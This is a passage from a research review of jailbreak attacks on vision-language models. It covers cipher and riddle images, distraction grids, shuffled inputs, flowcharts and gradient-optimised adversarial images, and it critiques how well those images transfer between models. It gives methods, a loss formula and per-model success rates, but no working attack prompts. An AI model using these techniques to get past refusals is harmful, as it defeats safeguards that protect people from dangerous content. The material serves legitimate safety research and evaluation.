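Pictures did better than text in only 11 of the 23 comparisons. Claude answered 65 of the 159 requests when the cipher was in picture form and 17 when it was in text form. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 23 and 24, and on the other four models the two versions of the cipher differed by 1 to 13 requests. Picture riddles did worse than text riddles on all five models that received both.

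Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted both ciphers but answered nearly half of the requests when a picture hinted at the missing words. For word replacement, part of the gap between the picture and text versions may come from the scoring. The main text counts only full compliance as success, but an appendix on word replacement also counts partial compliance. About a third of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to the text version were partial, so applying the looser rule only to the pictures would have exaggerated their advantage over text.

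The number of attempts also affects whether the picture or the text version looks more dangerous. On a single attempt, word replacement succeeded on Claude 3.6% of the time with pictures and 6.1% with text. After five attempts, the rates were 12.9% with pictures and 8.1% with text. The same reversal occurred with replaced objects on Qwen3-VL-32B.

The averages also combine very different kinds of harm. With word replacement in pictures, GPT-5.2 answered half of the misinformation requests but none of the chemical and biological ones.

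### When the model can't solve the puzzle

As with typographic attacks, a low success rate may mean that the model misunderstood the request rather than refused it, and the judges' labels help to separate the two. The table shows percentages of individual answers. The last column, calculated from the published figures, gives full compliance as a share of the answers that the judges did not label as misunderstandings.

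| Model and attack | Refused | Misunderstood | Fully complied | Complied, excluding misunderstandings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, text cipher | 95.2 | 0.6 | 3.9 | 4 |
| Claude, visual cipher | 45.8 | 37.2 | 13.5 | 21 |
| Claude, text riddle | 37.9 | 37.1 | 22.2 | 35 |
| Claude, picture riddle | 25.8 | 67.8 | 5.4 | 17 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, text riddle | 27.1 | 38.1 | 33.8 | 55 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, picture riddle | 12.4 | 70.4 | 16.7 | 56 |

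Claude misunderstood more than a third of the visual ciphers and almost none of the text ones, so the raw success rates understate how much the pictures weakened its refusal. Misunderstanding explains the whole disadvantage of picture riddles for Qwen3-VL-235B but only part of it for Claude, which still complied less often with pictures even after excluding the cases it misunderstood.

These adjusted figures are rough. A model can refuse a suspicious-looking puzzle without solving it, and the puzzles it misunderstands may hide requests it would have refused. The judges also found misunderstanding hard to identify. They were unanimous on 84% of answers, but their most common disagreement was over whether an answer was a misunderstanding or full compliance.

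*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* states in its lay summary that Claude refused the text cipher 89% of the time. That figure is the share of requests for which no attempt fully succeeded, so it also counts any failures in which Claude did not refuse. The difference hardly matters for the text cipher, because Claude refused nearly every request, but it would matter a great deal for the visual cipher.

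One team in the ATLAS Challenge 2025, a jailbreaking contest, ran into the same limit. According to *Pushing the Limits of Safety* (2025), the team did poorly in the first phase, when it put most of its tactics into the image, and better in the second, after it moved some of them into the typed text. The team attributed this to models understanding text in images less well than typed text, but the two phases were not a controlled comparison.

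If some of these attacks fail because the model has poor vision, better vision could make them more effective. Suppose a model solves 30% of the puzzles and complies with half of the requests it uncovers, so the attack succeeds 15% of the time. If its successor solves 90% and still complies with half, the success rate rises to 45%. To keep the rate at 15%, the successor would have to comply with only about one in six of the requests it uncovers.

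That rise isn't inevitable, because developers can improve safety training at the same time. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 14.5% of the visual ciphers, while Gemini 3 Flash answered 97.5%. The Pro model is unlikely to be that much worse at reading symbols, and the gap was almost as large for the text cipher, which requires no vision. Its lower rate is more likely due to greater caution.

### Harmful meaning with a weak refusal signal

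Based on two measurements, the ICML team tentatively suggests that the replacement attacks succeed because the model identifies the harmful meaning too late to trigger a refusal.

For the first, the team computed the refusal direction in Qwen3-VL-32B with Arditi and colleagues' method. At each layer, they compared this direction with the activations at the last three tokens of the input and kept the highest similarity. In the late layers, harmful text gave the strongest refusal signal and harmful images a moderate one. The signal was much weaker when a harmless object replaced the dangerous one.

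The second measurement used a logit lens on Qwen3-VL-8B. This technique applies the model's final word-choosing step to an earlier layer to show which word would come next if processing stopped there. The team took 20 pictures of dangerous objects, made a copy of each with the object replaced by a harmless one, and asked the model to name the object in one word. With the edited pictures, words such as "weapon" remained prominent in the middle and later layers, and the harmless words recovered only near the end. Within the image, the harmless words were strongest at the replacement object and the dangerous ones in the surroundings.

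Together, the results suggest that the model infers the danger from context while its refusal signal stays low. Wei and colleagues similarly found that a model can detect harm and still answer.

But the refusal signal was also much weaker with text replacement, so the effect isn't specific to pictures. The two measurements also come from different models, and naming an object in an edited photograph is a different task from answering a harmful request about it. A simpler explanation of the first result is that the signal was weak because the input contained neither harmful words nor a visible harmful object.

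The team also measured the refusal signal too early, before the model had written anything. The attack prompts include an instruction to work out the hidden meaning before carrying out the task, so the team would have missed a signal that appeared only once the model had decoded the request. To test the explanation, researchers could track the signal through the answer, then strengthen it at the point of decoding and see whether the model refuses.

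### Overload or disguise

Some attackers fill the image with other material instead of encoding the request. Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2026), in *Overloading Large Vision-Language Models for Jailbreaking*, argue that processing a dense mixture of text and pictures weakens a model's ability to refuse. But a crowded layout usually also rewords or scatters the request, and this disguise could weaken refusal regardless of how much else the image contains.

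They began by comparing simple inputs with complex ones. A simple input had an openly harmful typed request and a picture with a blank strip below it. In the complex version, the typed request was milder and the strip contained the harmful phrase. Models refused the complex inputs less often. When Qwen2-VL did refuse them, it was less certain of its first word, as measured by entropy:

$$H=-\sum_w p(w)\log_2 p(w)$$

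where p(w) is the probability that the model gives to the word w. A model that gives one opening word 90% and another 10% has an entropy of 0.47 bits. At 50% each, the entropy is 1 bit.

The team also blocked the flow of information from parts of the image to the typed text, then measured how far the probability of the first refusal word fell:

$$\text{refusal contribution}=\frac{p_{\text{normal}}-p_{\text{blocked}}}{p_{\text{normal}}}$$

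If blocking lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.6, the contribution is 0.25. The contribution was larger for complex inputs, especially the strip with the words, and the team took this as a sign of heavier processing across text and image.

Disguise explains these results just as well as overload does. The typed text was milder in the complex inputs, which would make refusal less likely and less certain even without overload. The harmful phrase in those inputs was in the strip, so a model had to use information from the strip to refuse. In the simple inputs, the strip was blank.

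The full attack, INFER+, combines two inputs. In the first, the typed text points to an instruction in the image, which points to a harmful phrase elsewhere in the image. The second adds written rules for the answer and repeats the material in a branching layout, which the team adjusted to make a model's first word as uncertain as possible. On MM-SafetyBench, INFER+ succeeded 74.5% of the time on Qwen3-VL-8B and 82.8% on GPT-4.1 mini, compared with 4.4% and 12.6% for an ordinary typographic attack.

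Removing the crowded layout lowered the success rate by only 1.4 to 5.3 percentage points on the five open models. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the first input alone succeeded 44.2% of the time, and the attack without the crowded layout still reached 69.2%. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from something else, such as the added rules or the second attempt. Removing only the rules made almost no difference on that model, which may mean the parts can substitute for one another. Using two inputs also makes each part look less important, because one input can succeed when the other fails.

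### Distracting pictures

Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Distraction is All You Need for Multimodal Large Language Model Jailbreaking*, came closer to separating the two explanations. Their attack splits a harmful request into three smaller questions, draws each one as an image, and places them in a grid with nine unrelated pictures. They varied the parts on GPT-4o, using 750 requests from HADES:

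| Content of the image | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Whole request | 3.2% |
| Three smaller questions | 18.8% |
| Three questions and nine squares of random noise | 20.0% |
| Three questions and nine copies of one picture | 24.7% |
| Three questions and nine similar pictures | 32.5% |
| Three questions and nine contrasting pictures | 43.7% |

The noise squares serve as a control because they fill the same space in the grid as the pictures. They raised the success rate by only about one point, so a larger image with more squares is not enough to weaken refusal. Contrasting pictures raised it by 25 points, so the content of the extra pictures mattered much more.

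Yang and colleagues attribute this to distraction, since the model has more varied material to process. But a grid of everyday photographs may also make the whole input look harmless. The typed instruction is another complication because it includes a statement that the pictures may contain useful information. Without that statement, the success rate was 39.7%.

Splitting the request raised the success rate by almost 16 points before the team added any pictures. Splitting disguises the request, because each smaller question reveals less of its purpose. Splitting it further, into six questions, raised the rate to 29.9%, but with nine questions it fell to 27.5%. The main experiments don't test the whole request surrounded by the nine contrasting pictures, which would be the most informative combination. If GPT-4o still refused almost every time in that test, distraction would seem to help only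 when the request is already disguised.

### Shuffled pieces

Shuffling disguises a request without adding anything to it. In *Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models via Shuffle Inconsistency*, Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2025) cut images into four blocks, rearranged the blocks, and scrambled the words of the typed request. A judge model scored the answers, and the attack tried up to ten versions, stopping if one succeeded.

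Shuffling the text raised the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o more than shuffling the images did. On 97 requests about illegal activity, attacks succeeded 13.4% of the time with the original inputs, 35.1% with shuffled images, 67.0% with shuffled text and 80.4% with both shuffled.

Repeated attempts explain much of the increase. A single random shuffle of both image and text succeeded on 28 requests (28.9%), compared with 13 (13.4%) for the original inputs. The paper doesn't test ten attempts with the original inputs. If each attempt had an independent 13.4% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed on about 76% of the requests. Differences between requests would lower that figure, but it could still be well above 13.4%.

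ChatGPT-3.5 judged the answers both during the search and in the final scoring. Each attempt gave it another chance to misclassify a harmless answer as harmful, which would end the search and count as a success. A different judge for the final scoring would have reduced this problem.

### Flowcharts

In a flowchart attack, the image shows a harmful task as a series of boxes, and the attacker types a request for more detail. For *Image-to-Text Logic Jailbreak*, Zou, Li and Chen (2024) drew charts by hand for 70 requests and used an image generator to make others for the same requests. The attack succeeded against GPT-4o 92.8% of the time with the hand-made charts and 17.1% with the generated ones, which matched the requests less closely. The attack evidently depends on a chart the model can interpret.

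Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *FC-Attack*, automated the drawing of the charts and counted a request as a success if any of three chart shapes worked. On 50 requests, the success rate was 94% against Gemini 1.5 Flash, 30% against GPT-4o and 4% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With only one step in the chart, the rates were 86%, 14% and 2%.

The chart attack has more in common with FigStep's unfinished list, which also prompts the model to complete a harmful task, than with attacks that overload the model or completely hide the request. Overload can't explain the result for Gemini, because a one-step chart is hardly crowded. Complete concealment can't explain it either, because the charts openly contain some harmful information. Longer charts worked better on GPT-4o, but this isn't clear evidence of overload, because each added step also gives the model more of the answer.

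## Images optimised on one model and tried on others

In the attacks described so far, a person could usually find the request, or part of it, in the image. An optimised image may show only a panda or coloured noise. The attacker types the harmful request openly and adjusts the image's pixels until one model, the source model, answers it. This requires access to the source model's weights, so the attack matters in practice mainly if the image also works on a hosted model.

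### How an image is optimised

The attacker starts with any picture and a list of harmful requests, each paired with the kind of answer they want. They attach the picture to a request and compute the probability the model gives the wanted answer. The gradient shows which way to shift each pixel to make that answer more probable. The attacker shifts all the pixels slightly and repeats this many times, leaving the model's weights unchanged.

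Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, minimise a loss that amounts to

$$L(x)=-\sum_{n}\sum_{m}\log p_m(y_n\mid q_n,x)$$

where x is the image, qₙ a harmful request, yₙ the wanted answer and pₘ the probability that model m gives to that answer. With one source model, the sum over m has a single term. With several, the same image has to work on all of them.

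Suppose the answer the attacker wants has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Their product is 0.08, so the loss is −ln 0.08, or about 2.5. If the attacker's changes raise all three probabilities to 0.9, the product is 0.73 and the loss falls to about 0.3. Many attackers use only the opening words of a compliant answer as the target and rely on the model to continue the answer.

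Because the same image is optimised on many requests, it often works on other requests too, which makes it universal on the model it was optimised on. The loss does not reward it for working on models not used in the optimisation.

### Why transfer seemed likely

Earlier research gave good reasons to expect transfer anyway. Images optimised to fool one image classifier often fool others, and optimising on several classifiers at once tends to improve transfer. Text jailbreaks that GCG found on open language models also worked on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's Bard, although a later paper, *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, disputed how general such jailbreaks are. Several teams had already shown that optimised images could jailbreak open vision-language models.

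The first reports of image transfer were mixed. Qi and colleagues found that images optimised on one open model made other models produce more toxic text, but Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this did not show full jailbreaks transferring. Bailey and colleagues optimised images on two models together for other kinds of attack and could not get them to transfer.

Niu and colleagues made the strongest early claim. They optimised images on three versions of MiniGPT-4 and reported that these worked on four other open models, including LLaVA and InstructBLIP. Schaeffer and colleagues raise several objections:

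- Niu and colleagues counted any answer that did not open with a stock refusal phrase, so nonsense could pass as a jailbreak.
- Their definition of success included merely rephrasing the request or describing a harmful picture, and some of their images started out as pictures of weapons.
- They did not report how often the target models complied without the optimised image. Their rate for LLaVA, about 25%, was close to what Schaeffer and colleagues typically saw without any attack.
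- Many of the differences they reported were about 5 percentage points, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues saw swings of about 10 points from the randomness of the models' answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues also gave LLaVA a request from one of Niu and colleagues' published examples, but without an image. The model wrote almost the same answer as the published one. Some images may still have transferred, but the published rates can't establish this without a baseline.

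### A test on more than 40 models

Schaeffer and colleagues then ran a much larger test on more than 40 open vision-language models, 18 of which they built themselves. Most came from Prismatic, a suite of models that pair different encoders and language models but are otherwise built in similar ways, so the team could check whether an image transfers better when the source and target share a part.

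They optimised images on 30 models individually, starting from either noise or a photograph and using three sets of requests and answers. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and how useful the answers were. Requiring usefulness avoids one of the problems with Niu and colleagues' scoring, because gibberish gets no credit.

Every image jailbroke the model it was optimised on, and safety training of the underlying language model made little difference. The images had little or no effect on any other model, even one that shared an encoder or a language model with the source model. Changing the starting picture or the set of requests did not improve transfer.

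Optimising an image on several models at once did not improve transfer either. The team made one image for each of three groups, with eight models in each group. Each image worked on all eight models in its group, including on requests not used to make it, but failed on every model outside the group. Jailbreaking eight models together took about as many steps as jailbreaking one and reached a similar loss.

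This negative result is more convincing because the models were so similar. Images should transfer more easily between models from one suite, built with one recipe, than between models from different developers. But the team tried only a fairly standard form of optimisation. They write that a better method might have changed the findings, and they explicitly don't rule out that transferable images exist.

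### Transfer between near-copies

To find out how similar two models must be for an image to transfer, Schaeffer and colleagues compared models that started from the same encoder, language model and connector weights and differed in one detail of training. With the optimised image, the source model scored about 87.5% on a measure that combines harmfulness and usefulness.

| How the target differed from the source | Score without the attack | Score with the optimised image |
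|---|---|---|
| Additional training data | about 15% | 40–60% |
| Two further passes over the same data | about 30% | about 40% |
| Two training stages instead of one | – | no transfer |

Transfer weakened gradually with further training. An image worked better on versions of the model trained for another quarter or half pass than on versions trained for one or two more passes.

In a final experiment, the team set aside one of nine closely related models as the target and optimised an image on one, two or all eight of the others. For most targets, transfer increased with the number of source models, and with eight the scores came close to the maximum. The exception was the model trained in two stages, which resisted even an image optimised on all eight others.

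The risk is more realistic for a company that lightly fine-tunes a public model and puts it behind an application than for a hosted model such as GPT-5. An attacker can download the public model and make more variants of it, but is unlikely to have eight near-copies of GPT-5. This is an extrapolation, because the results come from research models and not from deployed applications.

### Too much freedom, or a different connector

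Schaeffer and colleagues offer two conjectures to explain why the images transferred so poorly. The first is that pixels give the optimiser too much freedom. A text attack that chooses 20 tokens from a large vocabulary has roughly 10¹⁰⁰ options, while a 512-by-512-pixel colour image has roughly 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, so the optimiser can easily find an image that exploits only peculiarities of the source model. This would also explain why jailbreaking eight models at once was no harder than jailbreaking one, since eight models hardly restrict such a large space.

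The number of images an attacker can choose from can't be the whole explanation, because attacks on image classifiers have a huge choice too and often transfer. If an attacker can shift each colour value of a 224-by-224 image by up to eight steps out of 256 in either direction, there are 17¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ possible images, or about 10¹⁸⁵⁰⁰⁰. Classifiers may rely on more similar features than vision-language models do, because they often learn the same categories from the same photographs.

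The second conjecture is that transfer depends critically on how a model feeds visual information into its language model. The team suspects this because two-stage training was the only variation that blocked transfer completely. In two-stage training, developers first train the connector between the encoder and the language model alone, then train it together with the language model. The second stage therefore starts with a different connector from the one in single-stage training.

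Two models could respond alike to every ordinary picture and still respond differently to an optimised one, as a made-up example shows. Both models use the same encoder, which describes each picture with two numbers that are nearly equal for all photographs. One model's connector passes on only the first number, and the other's passes on only the second. For a photograph at (2, 2), both connectors pass on the same value. An optimised image at (9, 2) has a strong effect on the first model and none on the second. An image at (9, 9) affects both, but might still fail on a third model whose connector uses some other feature. Real encoders produce thousands of numbers, so there are many directions in which models can respond differently.

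The evidence for this conjecture comes mainly from one variation in training. Two-stage training also changes how much training each part receives, so it doesn't isolate the connector. A more direct test would use two models that differ only in the connector's starting weights and check whether an image optimised on one transfers to the other.

### Three later explanations

Since 2025, three papers have claimed to make optimised images that transfer better. Each starts from its own explanation of why earlier ones failed.

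The first of these explanations is that the images are fragile. Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *FORCE*, find that an ordinary optimised image lies in a narrow minimum of the loss, where small changes raise the loss sharply. For an image made on LLaVA-1.5, changing the pixels by about 3% of their range in the worst direction was enough to break the attack, and so was changing the model's weights by 0.0002. This fits Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that continued training, which changes a model's weights, gradually weakens an image's effect.

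Lin and colleagues trace this fragility to the optimised image's reliance on very specific activations in the model's earlier layers and on fine detail. They mixed the image's activations with those from a normal picture. In layer 31, near the end of the model, the attack still worked when 40% of the mixture came from the normal picture. In layer 11, it worked only when more than 90% came from the optimised image. The image also came to rely more on fine detail than on broad shapes as optimisation continued. Their method, FORCE, discourages both kinds of reliance.

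In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) give an explanation closer to Schaeffer and colleagues' first conjecture. They argue that unrestricted pixel patterns overfit to the source model, and that requiring an exact sequence of words makes the loss landscape too jagged to search well. Their method, UltraBreak, favours smooth patterns that still work when moved or resized, and rewards answers close in meaning to the target.

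UltraBreak images contain shapes that resemble letters. Cui and colleagues suggest that such patterns transfer because many models learn to read text and recognise simple shapes. If they are right, different encoders would process these patterns in a similar way, whereas an ordinary optimised image exploits details that matter only to one model. UltraBreak images may then have something in common with typographic attacks, though their shapes don't spell out a request.

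Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Connectivity*, argue that successful images form connected regions, whereas earlier methods stop at a single successful image. They made two images that jailbroke Qwen3-VL-8B and tested 21 blends along a straight line between them, of which 12 worked. When they optimised a curved path between the same two images, all 21 points tested on it worked. Their method searches along such a path, guided by small classifiers that predict how the target models will respond.

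This is good evidence that the images that succeed on one model form a connected region, but it doesn't show that this region overlaps with another model's. It also doesn't contradict Lin and colleagues, because a connected path can still be very narrow.

### How much the image adds on open models

Cui and colleagues' paper has the best controls of the three. They optimised one image on Qwen2-VL-7B and tested it on other open models with hundreds of different requests. They also reworded each request to ask for steps and told the model to begin its answer with a set phrase. The attack success rate therefore reflects both the image and the wording, but they also tested the changed wording without an image. The table gives success rates in percent.

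| Model and requests | Plain request | Changed wording, no image | Changed wording and optimised image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B (source), SafeBench | 18.4 | 15.9 | 81.6 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, SafeBench | 22.9 | 51.1 | 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, SafeBench | 14.3 | 12.4 | 60.3 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B, SafeBench | 46.0 | 7.6 | 66.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6, SafeBench | 80.3 | 92.1 | 88.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B (source), AdvBench | 0.4 | 10.2 | 72.7 |
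| Qwen-VL-Chat, AdvBench | 1.9 | 10.4 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, AdvBench | 0.0 | 0.4 | 35.8 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B, AdvBench | 2.1 | 2.1 | 30.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6, AdvBench | 21.4 | 91.2 | 92.9 |

On LLaVA-1.6, the image contributed almost nothing. The prompt's wording alone raised the compliance rate on AdvBench from 21% to 91%, and on SafeBench the model complied slightly more often without the image. Including LLaVA-1.6 in the average therefore overstates how well the attack transfers.

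By contrast, adding the image raised the AdvBench rate on the other three targets, by 62 points for Qwen-VL-Chat, 35 for Qwen2.5-VL and 28 for GLM-4.1V. The two Qwen targets share a name and developer with the source, although Cui and colleagues note that their training differed. GLM-4.1V comes from another developer, so its result is more important. Kimi-VL, also from another developer, went from 4.4% on plain AdvBench requests to 30.4% with the full attack, but the team did not report testing the wording alone on that model.

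Part of the increase could come from attaching any image, since even a blank one can change how often a model refuses. The team did not report results for the same wording with a blank image. The closest substitute is an image they optimised for the same purpose without restricting its pattern. With that image, the AdvBench rate was 2.3% on Qwen2.5-VL and 9.4% on GLM-4.1V, compared with 35.8% and 30.0% for UltraBreak. Most of the AdvBench increase on these two models must therefore depend on what is in the image.

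The result for GLM-4.1V on SafeBench is less clear. The unrestricted image already produced a rate of 47.6%, so the pattern restrictions added only about 18 points. The full attack was 20 points above the plain request.

The comparison also supports the idea that too much freedom harms transfer. On SafeBench, removing the restrictions raised the success rate on the source model from 81.6% to 89.8% but lowered it on all four other models in this test. Restrictions alone were not enough, since the AdvBench rate on Qwen2.5-VL was only 2.9% when the team kept them but went back to demanding exact words.

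UltraBreak therefore contradicts the strongest reading of the negative result, that an optimised image can't transfer between models with different parts. It also weakens the connector conjecture, because the attack transferred to GLM-4.1V despite a different connector. But the answers were often less useful than the success rates suggest. On AdvBench, the average StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.45 on the source model, 0.27 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.19 on GLM-4.1V.

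Cui and colleagues' results for an older method, UMK, agree with Schaeffer and colleagues. UMK optimises an image and a string of text together. It succeeded on 97.8% of SafeBench requests on its source model and on 20.0% across the five other models, which complied with 40.6% without any attack. (The same paper tests Qi and colleagues' method, but that comparison says little about transfer, since its image succeeded on under 1% of requests even on the source.)

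### Many images for each request

The gains for FORCE are much smaller. Lin and colleagues made images on LLaVA-1.5-7B and tested them in two ways, with one image per request and with up to 100 different images per request. The second test is a form of best-of-k scoring. These are the success rates for 100 requests from MaliciousInstruct, a standard collection:

| Target | Ordinary optimised image, one try | FORCE, one try | FORCE, up to 100 images |
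|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 26% | 26% | 69% |
| InstructBLIP | 53% | 55% | 92% |
| Idefics3 | 36% | 42% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1% | 4% | 11% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 2% | 2% |

With one attempt, FORCE succeeded on at most six more requests in 100 than an ordinary optimised image. Most of the high success rates come from repeated attempts on three open models.

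The main comparisons also don't show how often the targets comply without an optimised image, which is the most important baseline. Cui and colleagues tested the same version of LLaVA-1.6 and found that it answered 21.4% of plain AdvBench requests on a single try. FORCE reached 43.8% on AdvBench, but with up to 100 images per request, and ordinary optimised images reached 35.2%. Repeating the plain request 100 times might do as well, given how much repetition alone achieved in Chouldechova and colleagues' test on Llama 2.

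Lin and colleagues also added random noise to their finished images. The strongest noise was as large as the biggest change they allowed during optimisation, yet it lowered the success rate on Idefics3 only from 64% to 62% or 63%, and weaker noise sometimes raised it. They interpret this as robustness, but it could also mean that the exact pattern hardly matters on this model and that the attack works by trying many slightly different images. Testing an equal number of unoptimised images with random noise would distinguish between these explanations.

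Lin and colleagues attribute the low rates on Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.2 to architecture, saying both process images and text together from the start. But Qwen2.5-VL has a separate encoder and connector. Stronger safety training is at least as plausible an explanation, especially since Cui and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL refused nearly every plain AdvBench request.

The paper also shows that text attacks, like image attacks, can transfer poorly. GCG strings made on a Mistral language model succeeded on 13% of MaliciousInstruct requests to Llama 3.2, compared with 2% for FORCE. On Qwen2.5-VL, GCG succeeded on 5% and FORCE on 11%. GCG did best, at 74%, on the version of LLaVA-1.6 that contains a Mistral language model. Similarity between the source and target models may matter for both text and image attacks.

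### When the attacker has studied the target

Zhang and colleagues report much higher rates. They optimised images on Qwen3-VL-8B, tried them on InternVL3.5-8B and Gemma-3-12B, and reran FORCE under the same conditions. They also removed parts of their own method to see what each contributed. The table shows average success rates (%) across the 13 scenarios of MM-SafetyBench.

| Attack | Qwen3-VL-8B (source) | InternVL3.5-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
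|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 5.9 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| FORCE | 72.5 | 66.1 | 74.6 |
| Jailbreak Connectivity | 74.6 | 70.0 | 78.6 |
| Without the path | 28.7 | 27.7 | 35.0 |
| Without the refusal classifier | 75.9 | 39.3 | 55.6 |
| Without the harmfulness classifier | 79.3 | 54.9 | 54.0 |

The baseline here is too low for prior compliance to explain the results. But the team did not test an unoptimised image with the same requests, so the table doesn't show how much of the increase depends on optimisation.

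Another difficulty is that the attacker has already studied the targets. For each target, the method trains two classifiers on the model's responses to other images, one to predict whether the model will refuse and one to predict whether an answer will be harmful. The attacker doesn't need the target's weights but must first send it many images. This is a realistic way to attack a hosted service, but it differs from making an image on one model and finding that it happens to work on another.

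The classifiers also seem to provide most of the transfer. Without the refusal classifier, success on the source hardly changed, but the rate on InternVL3.5 dropped to about half the source's rate. Without the path, success fell by similar amounts on the source and the targets, and the rate on InternVL3.5 was still 97% of the source's. The path therefore makes the attack stronger on the source and the targets without making it more transferable.

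The results for FORCE are harder to explain. FORCE uses no information about the targets, yet in this comparison it transferred almost as well as Jailbreak Connectivity and did slightly better on Gemma 3 than on its source model. In Lin and colleagues' own tests, it never exceeded 29% on Qwen2.5-VL or Llama 3.2, even with up to 100 images per request. The newer source model, different requests or a different judge might explain the gap. Ordinary optimised images also did unusually badly in Zhang and colleagues' tests. They succeeded only 23% of the time on Qwen3-VL-8B, the model they were optimised on, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues jailbroke every model they attacked. Until another team repeats the comparison, these rates are weak evidence against the earlier negative result.

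One smaller test used a single image with 40 unseen requests. On average, the attack succeeded on 34 of them with Qwen3-VL-8B and 22 with InternVL3.5. The paper does not report InternVL3.5's success rate for these requests without the image.

### Hosted targets

Cui and colleagues report both an attack rate and a baseline for five hosted models. Their image again came from Qwen2-VL-7B.

| Hosted model | Without the attack | With UltraBreak |
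|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 26.0% | 38.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28.0% | 42.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5 | 24.0% | 26.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.0% | 20.0% |

The first three are small or old models. Their rates fit a sample of about 50 requests, so the increases amount to only five to seven extra answers per model, which could partly be chance. The team left the most harmful requests out of this sample. It also changed the attack's wording and did not report results for the new wording alone, so the text could have caused the increases, as it did on LLaVA-1.6. UMK did almost as well on GPT-4.1 nano, at 37.8%, despite transferring poorly to open models.

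The attack made almost no difference to the success rate on GPT-5, and on Claude Sonnet 4.5 the rate fell by a third. Adding any image may make Claude Sonnet 4.5 more cautious, as a blank canvas did with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Cui and colleagues attribute the failures to the small size of their source model. In their tests within the Qwen family, transfer generally improved with a larger source and worsened with a larger target. Larger targets may also have better safety training, so size might not be the cause.

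Similarly, FORCE succeeded on at most 3% of requests to GPT-5 and 5% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 across three collections, even with up to 100 images per request. Lin and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 70% on hosted models, but going from one success in 100 to two is a relative improvement of 100%.

Some of those successes are also doubtful. In the paper's GPT-5 example, the question is about embezzlement, but the response contains general advice on cannabis products. In its Claude example, Claude responds to a question about poisoning a bird by discussing licensed pest control and asking what the user is trying to do. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied more often, at rates of 6% to 19%, but ordinary optimised images reached 4% to 16%.

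Only Jailbreak Connectivity claims high success on large hosted models from 2026. Zhang and colleagues report average success rates of 41.9% on GPT-5.6 and 47.1% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 17.3% and 19.7% for FigStep. The averages are still about 43% and 44% without the five MM-SafetyBench scenarios about politics, government decisions and professional advice, where models often comply anyway, so those scenarios don't account for the results.

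However, the paper gives no plain-text rates for either hosted model, and FigStep's rates cannot replace them, because a typographic attack can succeed less often than the same request typed as text. To show that the optimised images caused the harmful answers, researchers would need to send the same requests as plain text, with an ordinary photograph, and with the optimised image, using equal numbers of attempts. To show transfer to a model the attacker has not studied, they would also need to train the classifiers only on responses from other models.

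## Whether techniques carry over to other model families

Images optimised on one model rarely work on another, but an attacker can send the same typographic image to Claude, Gemini and Qwen, so one test shows whether both the image and the technique transfer. One test is not enough when an attacker keeps rewriting the picture and text in response to one model's answers, because that method might eventually work on every model even if each finished image-text pair worked on only one.

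### Older attacks on newer models

*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* also reran older attacks on the six models it had tested with ciphers and riddles. The older attacks were FigStep, HADES and MM-SafetyBench's three kinds of image (a written phrase, a generated picture, or both). The table gives best-of-five success rates in percent on HarmBench requests.

| Model | FigStep | Written phrase | Generated picture | Picture and phrase | HADES |
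|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.9 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 11.5 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.1 | 11.9 | 22.2 | 20.3 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.1 | 5.0 | 7.6 | 6.8 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.8 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 6.1 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 11.3 | 37.7 | 56.3 | 60.8 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 49.1 | 33.3 | 48.7 | 44.6 | 11.0 |

Which models are most vulnerable depends on the attack. Under FigStep, Claude Haiku 4.5 looks about as vulnerable as Qwen3-VL-235B, and Qwen3-VL-32B looks about as safe as the two Gemini models. With the combined picture and phrase, Qwen3-VL-32B is the most vulnerable of the six, and the attack succeeds against Claude a quarter as often as FigStep does. GPT-5.2 is the least vulnerable under both attacks.

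Two models from one family can also differ more than models from different developers. On FigStep, the Qwen models are 38 points apart, while Claude and the larger Qwen are 3 points apart. The smaller Qwen has the lower rate on FigStep, but its rate is 16 points higher than the larger model's on the combined attack, so it isn't consistently safer. Reading ability doesn't explain the FigStep gap well, because the smaller model answered slightly more requests than the larger one when the image showed only a written phrase, which it also had to read.

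Claude answered 46% of the FigStep requests but only 5% of the requests with a phrase written in the image, so written words alone are not enough to get past its refusals. FigStep also gives the model an unfinished list to complete, which made a large difference in Gong and colleagues' tests on older models. The list is a plausible cause here too, but the re-run doesn't test it separately.

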